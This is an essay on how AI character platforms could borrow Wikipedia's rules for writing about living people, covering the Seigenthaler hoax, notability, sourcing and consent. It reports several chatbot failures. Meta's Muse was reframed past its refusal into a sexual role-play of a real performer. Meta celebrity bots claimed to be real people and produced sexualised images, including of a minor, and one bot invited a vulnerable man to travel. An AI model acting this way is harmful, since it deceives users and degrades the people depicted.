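# What AI character platforms can learn from Wikipedia's rules on real people

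## How Wikipedia came to treat living people differently, and what a persona platform is

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started its English edition in January 2001, and by November 2026 it had about 7.3 million articles. According to Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, more than a million of its articles are about living people. These articles have stricter rules than those about rivers, battles or people long dead, because a mistake can hurt the person described as well as mislead readers. Wikipedia ran for almost five years without such a policy, until a bad hoax prompted it to adopt one.

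AI character platforms have a related problem because their users set up chatbots that talk in character, and some of the characters are real people, such as singers, athletes or Elon Musk. A chatbot that speaks as a particular person is a persona. The user who sets it up is its creator, and the real person it imitates is its subject. A persona platform is any service on which people make, share or talk to personas. These platforms are much younger than Wikipedia, and how much they can learn from it depends on how each kind of site works.

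### How Wikipedia runs

On most Wikipedia pages, a reader who spots an error can correct it, and the change appears at once. The page's history keeps every earlier version, with the time of each edit and the account name of whoever made it. In 2005, if an editor had not logged in, the history showed their internet address instead. Another editor can restore an older version in a few clicks. Editors who disagree argue on the article's talk page, and in principle the side with the better case under Wikipedia's policies wins, even if it is outnumbered.

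The English edition has about 55.7 million registered accounts, but only about 30,000 editors make more than five edits in a month. In November 2026 it had about 815 administrators, volunteers whom the community trusts to delete pages, lock them against editing and block users. There are more than a thousand biographies of living people for each administrator, so ordinary editors have to do most of the day-to-day checking.

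The hardest disputes over editors' conduct go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of about fifteen editors elected by other editors. Wales created it in December 2003, giving it some of the power he had held as the site's owner. Its rulings bind everyone, but it does not decide what articles should contain. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns and hosts the site. Its staff can step in on a page in extreme cases, but volunteers do the writing and nearly all of the policing.

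Three content policies govern what the volunteers may write. Neutrality means that an article represents the views in published sources fairly and in proportion. Verifiability means that readers can check what they read, so every quotation, and anything another editor is likely to challenge, needs a citation to a reliable source. A reliable source is roughly a publisher with editorial control and a reputation for checking facts. The ban on original research keeps out editors' own discoveries and interpretations, including any conclusion an editor reaches by combining two sources when neither source states it. Under these rules, Wikipedia editors summarize what other people have published, and they may not add something just because they know it happened.

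Wikipedia had versions of all three policies by 2005. They did nothing for John Seigenthaler.

### The Seigenthaler hoax

Seigenthaler, a 78-year-old retired newspaper editor from Nashville, had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s and was a pallbearer at his funeral. On May 26, 2005, somebody without an account created a short Wikipedia article about him. The anonymous author wrote that Seigenthaler had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy and that "nothing was ever proven." The author also claimed that he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984. In his USA Today op-ed *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, Seigenthaler (2005) wrote that only one sentence in the article was true, the one about his job with Robert Kennedy.

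On May 29 another editor corrected the spelling of "early" and left the rest of the page alone. Nobody edited it again until late September, probably because hardly anyone was reading it, and open editing relies on readers to notice errors. For *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the Signpost, a reporter tried to reconstruct which other pages had linked to the article and found very few, chiefly those on Robert Kennedy and the Freedom Riders.

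A friend told Seigenthaler about the page. On September 23 a colleague replaced the text with his official biography, noting that the previous entry was "bogus". The next day a Wikipedia editor rewrote that version because the colleague had copied it from another website, which created a copyright problem. The false text was gone from the article 120 days after it went up, but anyone could still open it in the page history. Seigenthaler contacted Wales, who wanted the old versions gone but, according to The Signpost, was unsure how to delete single revisions and asked in a chat channel for someone to do it. An administrator removed them on October 7 by the newspaper's account, or October 5 by Seigenthaler's. Seigenthaler counted to this second removal for his often-repeated figure of 132 days. Two other sites, Answers.com and Reference.com, copied Wikipedia automatically and kept showing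 the accusation for another three weeks.

He also wanted to know who had done it. The page history gave him an internet address used by a BellSouth customer, but the provider would not name the customer without a subpoena. To get one, Seigenthaler would have had to sue an unknown person, and he decided against it. Suing Wikipedia was not an option either, because a 1996 federal law protects online services from liability for what their users post. So he told the story in USA Today on November 29, and the press took it up. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, then traced the address to a delivery company in Nashville, and on December 9 a manager there, Brian Chase, delivered a letter of apology. According to Page's *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*, Chase had meant the biography as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia". Chase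 lost his job over it, and Seigenthaler persuaded the company to take him back.

The affair damaged Wikipedia's reputation for years. The business editor of the New York Times told staff not to use it to check anything. Wales's first remedy, in December 2005, was to stop people without accounts from creating new articles on the English edition, though they could still edit existing ones. Chase could have got around this by registering an account under any name he liked. The restriction also would not have led the editor who corrected a spelling on May 29 to check whether the sentence about the Kennedys was true.

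### From the hoax to a policy

Volunteers started a policy page on biographies of living persons on December 17, 2005, eight days after Chase's apology. Its central idea became much sharper over the following year, largely because of Wales.

At the time, an editor who doubted a sentence would usually leave it in place and add a "citation needed" tag, which warns readers and invites somebody to find a source. On May 16, 2006, Wales wrote to a Wikipedia mailing list that editors should remove unsourced information "aggressively", above all negative information about living people. Three days later he wrote that when an unsourced statement would be libel if false, and an editor is suspicious enough to want to tag it, the editor should "just remove the statement" and ask about it on the talk page. Both messages had the heading "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information".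 At the community's yearly conference that August, Wales said that many administrators and experienced editors had taken up the hard line on unsourced claims, and that the few who still shrugged and said "it's a wiki" were "falling by the wayside".

When an unsourced accusation is removed instead of tagged, whoever wants it in the article has to find a source first. A tag leaves the accusation up until somebody disproves it or loses patience, and the subject suffers in the meantime. Wikipedia loses some true sentences through removal, at least for a while, but Wales clearly thought it was worth it.

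Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy still cites those messages. Editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it has no source or a poor one, "without waiting for discussion", whether the material is negative, positive, neutral or just questionable. Anyone who adds or restores the material must show that it belongs. The rule covers every page of the site, including talk pages, edit summaries and drafts, and it protects anyone a page mentions as well as its subject. Editors are to write conservatively and respect the subject's privacy, and administrators may block those who keep breaking the policy. The policy also has detailed rules on which sources are good enough. Other Wikipedia articles may stay lopsided for a while on the assumption that someone will eventually fix them, but the policy requires biographies to be fair at all times.

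Under the later rule, the editor who fixed the spelling in Seigenthaler's article on May 29 should have removed the sentence about the assassinations immediately. But the rule only works once a reader who knows it reaches the page, and only one editor seems to have visited in four months. Immediate removal limits how long a false claim stays up after someone notices it, but does little to speed up discovery.

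The Foundation's board acknowledged as much in a statement in April 2009. Wikimedia Foundation's *Biographies of living people* (2009) begins by noting that Wikipedia articles had become a top search engine result for almost any query, so an employer or neighbor looking someone up was likely to land on one. The trustees thought volunteers were coping reasonably well with promotional articles and vandalism. They were more worried about articles on people who are only marginally well known, which editors often neglect and which improve slowly "if at all", and about persistent editors who set out to smear someone and are hard to identify and stop. Seigenthaler's page was both neglected and used to smear him, though its author was not particularly persistent and apparently bore no malice.

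The trustees asked four things of the volunteers. Every language edition that describes living people should have a policy calling for special attention to neutrality and verifiability. Editors should consider human dignity and privacy when they add or remove information, especially in articles "of ephemeral or marginal interest". The community should look into new technical ways to assess edits and make it easier for readers to report problems. People who complain about how Wikipedia describes them should be treated with "patience, kindness, and respect". The board approved the text unanimously, as the Wikimedia Foundation announced, and amended it in 2013. No edition's local policy may override it, but its wording is "urges", and the trustees set no deadline or penalty. They left the actual rules to the volunteers who would apply them.

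### How a persona is built

Character.AI is the persona platform that researchers have studied most. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 it had more than 20 million users, who had made 18 million chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though its site was still running when the company published *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

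*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that the form for creating a chatbot requires only a name and a greeting, the message that opens every conversation. The creator can also add a tagline to help other users find the character, a description to sketch its personality, and a definition to give the model longer instructions. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) reports a limit of 500 characters for the description and 32,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, for the definition. The chatbot is public unless the creator sets it to private or unlisted. An unlisted chatbot is hidden from search but open to anyone with the link.

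The platform then passes these fields to a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. When a user types something, the model writes the character's reply by continuing from the creator's text and the conversation so far. The creator neither writes these replies nor sees them in advance. Two users who open the same persona get the same greeting but then have different conversations. Kieserman and colleagues note that the fields record how a creator wants the chatbot to behave, which may not be how it behaves.

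Someone who wants a persona of a well-known politician only needs to type the politician's name and a greeting. The name appears many thousands of times in the model's training text, so the model can produce a passable imitation, with roughly the right views and mannerisms. If the same creator types a neighbor's name, the model has no information about the neighbor, but it will still answer in the neighbor's voice and make up what it says.

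### Who the personas depict

The best evidence on how often personas depict real people comes from Lee and Joseph. Between July 11, 2024 and January 15, 2025, they ran a program that visited Character.AI profiles. It started with users whose characters appeared on the front page, then moved on to the accounts they followed, and repeated this step with each new set of accounts. It took at most five characters at random from each user. The program collected 3,023,955 character pages, and they analyzed the 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

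Lee and Joseph estimated how many characters belong to a fandom, the following of a fictional world or celebrity. Few greetings include the fandom's name, so they used software to pick out the names of people and works in each greeting. They added the character's own name and grouped names that appeared together more often than chance would explain. Three language models then assigned each name to a fandom or marked it as ambiguous, and one of the researchers checked the results by hand. About a quarter of all characters belonged to a fandom on a cautious count, and over half did on the most generous one.

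Chats with fandom-related characters came to 22.3 billion, and most were with fictional ones. Characters from anime and other animated series accounted for 39% of these chats, and video game characters for 17%. About 2.2 billion chats, or roughly a tenth, involved real people: 6.6% involved members of K-pop groups, 2.4% other celebrities, many of them YouTubers, and 1.1% athletes. The ten most-used characters in the data include several anime characters, a bully, a billionaire and a psychologist, but no real people.

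The figure of 2.2 billion covers only the characters the crawl reached, which are a fraction of those on the site. Because the crawl began at the front page, it probably leans toward popular creators. The method also classifies characters by the names in their greetings, so a character that only mentions a singer can be counted in the singer's fandom. The figure is still good enough to indicate scale. People talked to imitations of real people billions of times, even though this was a minority use of Character.AI.

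The study provides no evidence about personas of private people, including whether they are rare, because its method could not have found them. A name had to occur in more than 25 greetings before the researchers considered it. It then had to fall into a group of at least five names, and the models had to recognize it as part of some fandom. A teacher whose pupils made two chatbots of her would be excluded at the first step. The crawl also left out private and unlisted characters.

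Use was also very uneven. About 48,000 characters, or 1.6% of the total, drew more than 80% of all chats, while the median character had 373. A small team could read the greetings of those 48,000 in a reasonable time, which would help a platform check personas of celebrities. It would probably miss the teacher's persona, which would be among the millions that almost no one opens. The Wikipedia article about Seigenthaler was similarly obscure in the summer of 2005, and four years later the Foundation's trustees worried about little-read articles like it.

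Another result is that only 33% of the characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. A moderator checking most of them would find just a name, a greeting and perhaps a tagline. Anything else the character says about its subject comes from the model or from what users tell it during the chat.

### How a persona differs from an article

Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article at a given moment reads the same text. If an editor deletes the sentence about the Kennedys, it is gone for every later reader of that page, and the page history shows when it was added and from what IP address. On a persona, the only shared text is in the fields that the creator filled in. Each reply is generated when a user asks for it, so if a persona accuses its subject of a crime in one conversation, there may be no sentence to delete. The next user may get the same accusation, a different one or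 none. Lee and Joseph say of chatbots in general that a company can easily put a warning label on a greeting but cannot easily control where the conversation goes after that.

A persona also speaks in the first person, whereas Wikipedia describes its subjects in the third person and cites its sources. A skeptical reader of the Seigenthaler article could have noticed that the claim had no source. If somebody had built a Seigenthaler persona and steered the conversation toward John F. Kennedy's assassination, the model might have produced a first-person confession, and users would not have expected a citation. The living-persons policy depends on editors being able to compare a statement with a source, and most of what a persona produces has no source.

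A platform can reasonably answer that none of this is meant as fact. Lee and Joseph judge most of Character.AI to be fairly harmless fan fiction, and fans were writing stories about real celebrities long before chatbots. A user who role-plays with a pop star knows they aren't talking to the real person. This is a good reason not to demand a citation for every line of dialogue. But Chase also thought he was writing for a joke site, and the people who later came across the page had no way of knowing that. Some harms also don't depend on anyone being fooled. Kieserman and colleagues found that many users come to Character.AI for romantic or intimate role-play. If the character in such a scene is a real person who never agreed to it, that person has a complaint even when every user knows it is make-believe, and checking sources would not address it.

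Conversations with a persona are also harder for outsiders to see than a Wikipedia article. Ma and colleagues, who studied 22,374 discussions among Character.AI users on Reddit, describe the site as a place for trying out roles and feelings in private, and that privacy seems to be much of its appeal. A conversation with a persona normally has one human reader. Seigenthaler's friend could come across the article and tell him, and Seigenthaler could then quote it in a national newspaper, give its exact date and start looking for its author. The subject of a public persona can find its name, its greeting, its creator's username and a count of how many times people have talked to it. They can also open their own chat, but they will see only what the model writes to them, not what it has written to anyone else.

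## Deciding which real people may be depicted

If someone wrote a Wikipedia article about their neighbor, editors would probably delete it, whether or not the neighbor minded, because there would be little published material to summarize. On Character.AI, the same person could create a working persona of the neighbor within minutes.

### Wikipedia's tests

Wikipedia's basic test for giving a person a separate article is notability. A person normally passes if several reliable, independent sources have covered them in some depth. Passing mentions don't count, nor does anything published by the person or their employer. Merit matters little, so a dull official with a dozen newspaper profiles can pass. An inspiring teacher whom no one has written about fails because volunteers may only summarize published work, not write from personal knowledge.

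For a living person, heavy coverage is not always enough, since the press can write a great deal about somebody's worst afternoon. Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, editors should generally not have an article on someone if all three of these conditions hold:

- Reliable sources cover the person only in connection with a single event.
- The person is otherwise low-profile and likely to remain so.
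- The event was not significant, or the person's role in it was not substantial or not well documented.

John Hinckley Jr., who shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, is famous for one event, but he has his own article because the assassination attempt was significant and his role in it was substantial and well documented. When all three conditions against having a separate article are met, editors usually move the facts into the article about the event and redirect the person's name there. Readers who search for the name can still learn what happened, but they won't find a biography built around one event.

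Editors often misapply the term "low-profile", according to Wikipedia's essay *Who is a low-profile individual*, which explains the policy but has no formal authority. Someone is high-profile if they have sought attention, for example by giving scheduled interviews as an expert, signing books or running for office. Someone is still low-profile if a local paper has profiled them, or if they speak to reporters only as an employer's press officer. So is the head of a fairly important company who avoids self-promotion, even if there is enough coverage for a Wikipedia article. A person's status can change. Cait O'Riordan was high-profile as a member of the Pogues, low-profile during many years of work behind the scenes, and arguably high-profile again once she went back on tour. By this standard, a person does not become a public figure just because a million people watch a clip of them.

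Editors arrived at these rules through heated arguments. The Signpost's *BLP, revisited* (2007) describes a week of fights over "single-incident biographies". Editors contested several deletions, and one administrator briefly lost the role for apparently offering to share deleted text. People worried most about subjects who had been children at the time, especially victims of crime. The arguments continued after the 2008 American election season, which made a number of people suddenly but narrowly famous. Wikipedia's essay *What is one event* includes "asking a question" and "landing a plane" among the single events that can lead to a debate over deleting someone's article.

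When Wikipedia covers someone relatively unknown, whether in their own article or another, editors should include only what is relevant to the reason the person is there, even if good sources offer more. They should often leave out a private individual's name if the press has not reported it widely. The policy is strictest about people known mainly because someone else harmed them. Too much detail, even if well sourced, can hurt them again, and editors must not take part in "prolonging the victimization", intentionally or not. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline for people, a crime victim whose story fits in no existing article should get a separate one only if they had a large role in a well-documented historic event.

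Wikipedia gives public figures much less protection. If several independent sources have reported a politician's alleged affair and it has become a public scandal, the politician's article should include the allegation and any denial, even if the politician dislikes it.

### Why Wikipedia does not ask permission

None of these tests depends on whether the subject agrees. If politicians could veto their articles, only the articles they liked would survive, and readers would have no reason to trust them. Coverage by independent sources is at least some evidence that the public has an interest in a person, and it gives editors something to check the article against.

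This harms people who never wanted a page. Daniel Brandt, the critic who traced the Seigenthaler hoax to a delivery company, had been trying since 2005 to get Wikipedia's article about him deleted. Volunteers debated deletion more than a dozen times before removing the article in 2007. An unwilling subject can point out errors and ask for deletion, but has no right to withdraw. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors considered "do no harm" as a rule of thumb while they were developing the living-persons policy. The current, weaker wording requires only that they always consider the possibility of harm. That seems right for an encyclopedia, which should carry an accurate account of a mayor's bribery conviction even though it harms the mayor.

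This argument does not apply as well to personas. Newspaper profiles of a singer show that people want to know about her, and an article can give them facts. A persona mostly gives them an imitation to talk to, and it's much less clear why press coverage should entitle anyone to that.

### Four possible rules for a persona platform

A platform could allow personas of anyone, of public figures only, of people who have agreed, or of no real people at all.

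Letting users depict anyone takes a platform little effort, and it protects some uses that are easy to defend. Somebody who dreads asking their boss for a raise, for example, might rehearse with a chatbot that plays the boss. If the conversation stays private, it's hard to say how this harms the boss. Publishing the same persona is harder to defend, because strangers don't need to rehearse that conversation. Pupils who publish a chatbot of their teacher may well want to humiliate her, and most of what it says about her will be made up.

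Even private rehearsal can go badly. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports on Vanniall, an adult performer whose fans had told her that they practiced talking to her with chatbots. She posed as a fan and asked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to play her at a convention where a real fan had recently grabbed her and tried to pull her toward the bathrooms. Muse at first declined to portray her as someone who never says no, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it was willing to create an identical "fictional" version of her, and with light prompting it played out a sexual scene in which the character welcomed every advance. A fan who practices on that character learns to expect the real woman to say yes. Moderators also had no persona page to reject, because Muse took on the role in an ordinary chat.

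Limiting personas to public figures would protect private people while leaving room for parody and political speech. Voters could mock a senator with a chatbot that dodges every question, and a teacher could have a class question an imitation central banker about interest rates. The model also has to invent less about well-known people. But platforms would need a way to decide who counts as a public figure. Checking whether someone has a Wikipedia article is easy to automate, but it would admit many low-profile people and ignore the restraint with which Wikipedia's editors treat them. Moderators also can't tell from a person's fame how people will use the persona. A pop star is a public figure by any definition, but users may want her persona for sexual role-play rather than to comment on her music.

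A consent rule lets people decide whether they may be depicted. Without one, they have to discover AI characters based on them and then complain, which is hardest for those without staff or lawyers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, made a similar point about intimate imagery. It found AI-generated impersonation to be "non-consensual by default" and wanted Meta to treat it as a sign that consent was missing, even if the person depicted had not reported it. The board expected this to help people who are not public figures most.

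Requiring consent works badly for satire because few politicians would license a chatbot that makes them look foolish. The platform would end up with flattering personas of powerful people. Wikipedia avoids this by not asking its subjects for permission. The platform would also have to verify that the person who consented really was the subject.

If a platform bans all characters based on real people, its moderators don't have to judge whether someone is famous enough to depict or check whether they gave permission. But the ban also removes satirical portrayals of senators and characters based on central bankers, and creators can try to get around it by changing a letter in a name. Moderators would still have to decide whether a supposedly fictional character, such as a billionaire with a rocket company, is too close to a real person.

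Fan-fiction archives have faced this choice for more than twenty years. FanFiction.Net, one of the oldest and largest, does not accept stories about actors, musicians and other contemporary real people. Archive of Our Own, run by the nonprofit Organization for Transformative Works, accepts them. Under its terms, a story is not harassment just because its subject is real, or even because the subject comes to harm in the plot. But a writer who deliberately puts such a story in front of its subject, for instance by dedicating it to them as a gift, may be harassing them. FanFiction.Net's rule is easier to apply, while Archive of Our Own's gives writers far more freedom and focuses on how they behave toward the real person.

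The permissive rule is a reasonable starting point for celebrity personas, because much of what people do with them is a new form of fan fiction. But a story's author chose every sentence in it, and a moderator who receives a complaint can read all of it. A persona's creator has written perhaps one paragraph, and the user takes part in the scene instead of reading about it. A platform therefore cannot judge a persona the way an archive can judge a published story.

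### What platforms allow now

Character.AI's written rule is close to a consent rule. Its community guidelines prohibit impersonating public figures or private individuals, and using someone's name or likeness "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, from a service that archives companies' terms, records the clause as of May 11, 2026, and notes that the guidelines do not define "permissible contexts". ConductAtlas found the same text on October 21. The practice looks much looser, since Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, still listed real-life people among the possible characters in August 2026.

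The company has been stricter about who may talk to these personas. In early 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* reported that test accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could no longer open characters based on Jeff Bezos, Billie Eilish or popular fictional worlds such as The Hunger Games, though an adult account could. The company was then facing two lawsuits over harm to minors, one of which alleged that an Eilish chatbot had urged a teenager to "do something" about his parents' limits on screen time. The restriction may have protected some teenagers who gave their real age, but it did nothing for Eilish, whose imitation remained available to adults. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit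 Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

A new owner may soon take over both the rule and the personas. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on December 2, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but accounts belonging to users under 18 would not transfer. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

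JanitorAI is another persona platform. Its *Harassment* policy, last edited on May 11, 2026, bars depictions of private individuals but permits depictions of people with "widely recognized celebrity status". Influencers, streamers and sex workers do not qualify as celebrities and may not be depicted. Most of them would count as high-profile under Wikipedia's essay because they seek an audience every day. JanitorAI's stricter rule still makes sense for chatbots. A streamer makes a living from talking to fans, so a persona competes with the streamer's own work, which an article could not do. Most streamers also have less protection from obsessive fans than a film star does. The policy also covers streamers' avatars, slight changes of name, and fictional framing if the real person remains identifiable. Muse's "fictional" Vanniall would break the policy in two ways.

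Meta's written rules on depicting real people looked strict. In 2024 it launched AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots, with a usage policy that let people make AI versions only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. In early 2025 the technology site Futurism described rules that barred impersonating a living person or depicting anyone who had died within the past hundred years. NBC had nonetheless found chatbots of Taylor Swift and Justin Bieber on Meta's services.

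A much bigger breach came to light in August 2025, when Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* identified dozens of chatbots that used celebrities' names and likenesses, including those of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had built many of them, but a Meta product leader had made at least three, including two of Swift. Users had interacted with that employee's various chatbots more than ten million times. Over several weeks of testing, the celebrity chatbots routinely made sexual advances and often insisted that they were the real people. When asked for intimate pictures, chatbots of adult celebrities produced realistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. A chatbot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, generated a shirtless picture of him.

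Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement and said the tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities. But he defended the celebrity characters themselves, saying that Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed characters the company had labeled as parodies. Some had no such label. Even with a label, the Swift character does not seem to have been parodying anything when it invited a test user to her tour bus. A label can tell users that the singer isn't really there, but it doesn't make a flirtatious character a parody. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* is stricter about labels, since disclosing the use of AI does not excuse an impersonation.

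The same investigation shows a limit of consent. One of Meta's chatbots invited a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York, and he died after a fall on the way. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Reuters does not report whether she had approved the variant, but her approval would not have made the chatbot safe for him.

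Meta's image tools show how weak a consent feature can be. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (July 2026) reported that Instagram users had to opt out if they did not want others to use their images, and that they received no notice when someone made an AI image with their likeness. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, from the same month, describes some control. People who appear in a "vibe", an AI-made post, receive a notice when someone publishes it, and they can delete posts and drafts that feature them. Both arrangements let others make the image first and leave the person in it to act if they object.

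### Grammarly's borrowed experts

Using people's names without permission can cause trouble even when nothing sexual or insulting is involved, as happened with the writing tool Grammarly in 2026. Its "expert review" feature, launched in 2025, gave paying users feedback on their work through AI-generated comments "inspired" by named authors and scholars, some of them dead. The names ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, and the company had apparently asked none of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

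Wired reported on Grammarly's Expert Review feature on March 4, and the linguistics blog Language Log called the practice "shockingly unethical" in *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. A week later the journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York. The complaint alleged that the company had "involuntarily conscripted" writers as unpaid experts, as quoted in *Grammarly Hit With Class Action Over 'Expert Review' AI Tool* (Atkins, 2026). Grammarly pulled the feature the same day, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*.

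King would pass any notability test, and nobody needs his permission to write an article about how he edits his prose. But Grammarly generated advice he had never given and used his name to sell it. The comments might have been good, but he had no say in them, and a writer's judgment about other people's writing is part of what the writer has to sell. This objection is stronger for a persona, which speaks in the first person as its subject rather than just claiming inspiration from them.

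### A senator, a murder victim and a man in a viral video

Wikipedia's three conditions distinguish fairly clearly between a serving senator, a student murdered by a stranger last month, and a man filmed shouting at a barista. The last row is a judgment about what a persona platform should do.

| | Senator | Murder victim | Man in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered only for one event? | No | Yes | Yes |
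| Otherwise low-profile, and likely to stay so? | No | Yes | Probably |
| Event minor, or role small or poorly documented? | No | Usually | Yes |
| Own Wikipedia article? | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Public persona without consent? | For satire, politics or teaching | No | No |

The senator has years of votes, speeches and campaigns behind her, so the one-event rule doesn't apply. Her prominence is enough for Wikipedia to allow an article about her, but a platform also has to consider what a persona of her is for. Such a persona can be legitimate, and a platform should not let her veto mockery or hard questions about her record. However, an article can stick to what she has said and done, whereas a persona will produce new statements when someone asks about a subject she has never discussed. If it says just before an election that she wants to close a hospital, a screenshot could mislead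 voters who never saw the parody label. Her public role also doesn't justify publishing a persona for sexual role-play with her.

The student's case would meet all three conditions unless the murder proved historically important, since the living-persons policy can still apply after such a recent death. If the coverage lasted, editors could write an article about the killing and redirect the student's name to it. A platform has no equivalent compromise, because a persona has to speak as somebody, in this case the victim. Users would mostly want to ask about the murder. That comes very close to the prolonged victimization that Wikipedia's editors must avoid, and the student cannot agree to it. Harrison Dupré's article links to an earlier Futurism report that Character.AI was hosting chatbots modeled on real school shooters and their victims.

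The man in the video should not have an article, and a persona of him would be worse. It would be based on about thirty seconds of his life and would replay them for anyone who asked. If he came to enjoy the attention and wanted to offer a persona of himself, Wikipedia's editors would still turn down an article, because his enthusiasm doesn't create coverage. But a platform would have little reason to refuse the persona once it had checked that it was really him.

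## Setting the standard for what may be said about a person

A serving senator passes every Wikipedia test for having an article, but editors still can't write whatever they like about her. They argue over single sentences, and they settle most of those arguments using the living-persons policy. An AI persona of the senator produces new sentences about her every time somebody talks to it.

### How editors check a sentence

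Suppose an editor adds a sentence to a mayor's article saying he was once treated for alcoholism. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires an inline citation for that sentence, meaning a footnote attached to the claim. The statement that he is the mayor probably doesn't need one, since nobody is likely to challenge it.

If the footnote is missing, the rule of immediate removal applies. The editor who removes the sentence doesn't have to show that it is false, or even believe that it is. The rule also covers flattering claims, such as a doubtful story about the mayor rescuing a drowning child. Editors who undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in a day normally risk a block, but removals under this rule are exempt. Editors disagree about what the exemption covers, so in heated cases the policy advises raising the matter on a noticeboard rather than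 relying on the exemption.

Wikipedia has much looser sourcing standards for other subjects. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles, roughly one in thirteen, contained at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025.

Suppose the editor then finds a source. A story that only tabloids have run isn't acceptable, on the reasoning that anything verifiable and worth including will also have appeared in a better source. The editor can't use a transcript from the mayor's divorce case either, even if it is genuine, because editors may not support claims about living people with court records or other public documents. Once a reliable newspaper has discussed the transcript, editors can sometimes cite it to supplement the newspaper's account. This keeps volunteers from searching files for damaging details that no reporter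 has thought worth publishing.

His ex-wife's blog can't be used as a source because she published it herself, and the same would be true of her self-published memoir. A professional columnist's blog on a newspaper's site may be acceptable if the newspaper's editors control it, but readers' comments on it never are. Wikipedia editors also have to watch for circular reporting, where a journalist copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the journalist as proof of it.

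The mayor's own website is a special case. Editors may use what living people publish about themselves if it meets five conditions:

- It is not unduly self-serving.
- It makes no claims about other people.
- It makes no claims about events that don't directly concern the author.
- There is no reasonable doubt that it is authentic.
- The article does not rest mainly on material of this sort.

If the mayor wrote on his website that he went into rehab in 2009, editors could cite the page for that, but not for his claim that his predecessor drank more.

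Even with a good source, editors still have to decide how to word a claim. The policy gives the example "John Doe had a messy divorce from Jane Doe." Editors should first ask whether the divorce matters to the article and whether reliable third parties have covered it. If so, they should write that the couple divorced and leave out "messy". They also may not hint at a third fact by putting two sourced facts side by side, such as a mayor entering a clinic in March and the city's finances collapsing in April.

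### Private details and invented pictures

Editors need more than a reliable source to publish personal information. They can give someone's full date of birth if reliable sources have published it widely, or if the person evidently doesn't mind. If the person complains, or is only just notable enough for an article, they should give only the year. They should never include home addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Relatives who aren't public figures have a strong claim to privacy, and editors should name them only if the name is well sourced and helps readers understand the subject. An editor who finds a phone number should delete it with a dull edit summary, to avoid attracting attention, and ask a small team of trusted volunteers to hide it from the page history.

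Under a separate rule, editors may not categorize a person by religion or sexual orientation, for example as one of the "gay politicians", unless the person has publicly identified that way and it is relevant to their public life.

The policy also forbids using a photograph out of context to show someone in a false or disparaging light, and calls for particular care with police mugshots. In 2025 the community extended its rules to AI-generated images. Wikipedia's page on AI image use records a "clear consensus against using AI-generated imagery" to depict living subjects. Editors deferred marginal cases, such as a real photograph heavily enhanced with AI or an AI picture that is itself famous. By November 2025, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* listed the ban as part of the living-persons policy.

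Whether the AI picture is flattering makes no difference, because a realistic portrait of the senator would look like a record of her face without being one. This is the closest that Wikipedia's rules come to addressing personas, since a persona imitates someone's speech in roughly the way an image generator imitates their face.

### Naming a suspect

Editors must presume a living person innocent until a court convicts them, whatever the police have done so far. Under the May 2024 wording, if the accused is not a public figure, editors "must seriously consider not including" material in any article that suggests the person committed the crime or has been accused of it. This requires editors only to consider leaving the material out.

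On August 22, 2025, an attacker stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Two days later, someone started a Wikipedia article about the killing, and an editor reportedly proposed deleting it that same day, arguing that the killing wasn't notable enough. Editors changed the text nearly 350 times in a little over a day and eventually decided to keep the article. They also fought over whether to name the suspect, and at least one editor removed his name. Critics in the press and on social media accused Wikipedia of trying to erase the story for political reasons.

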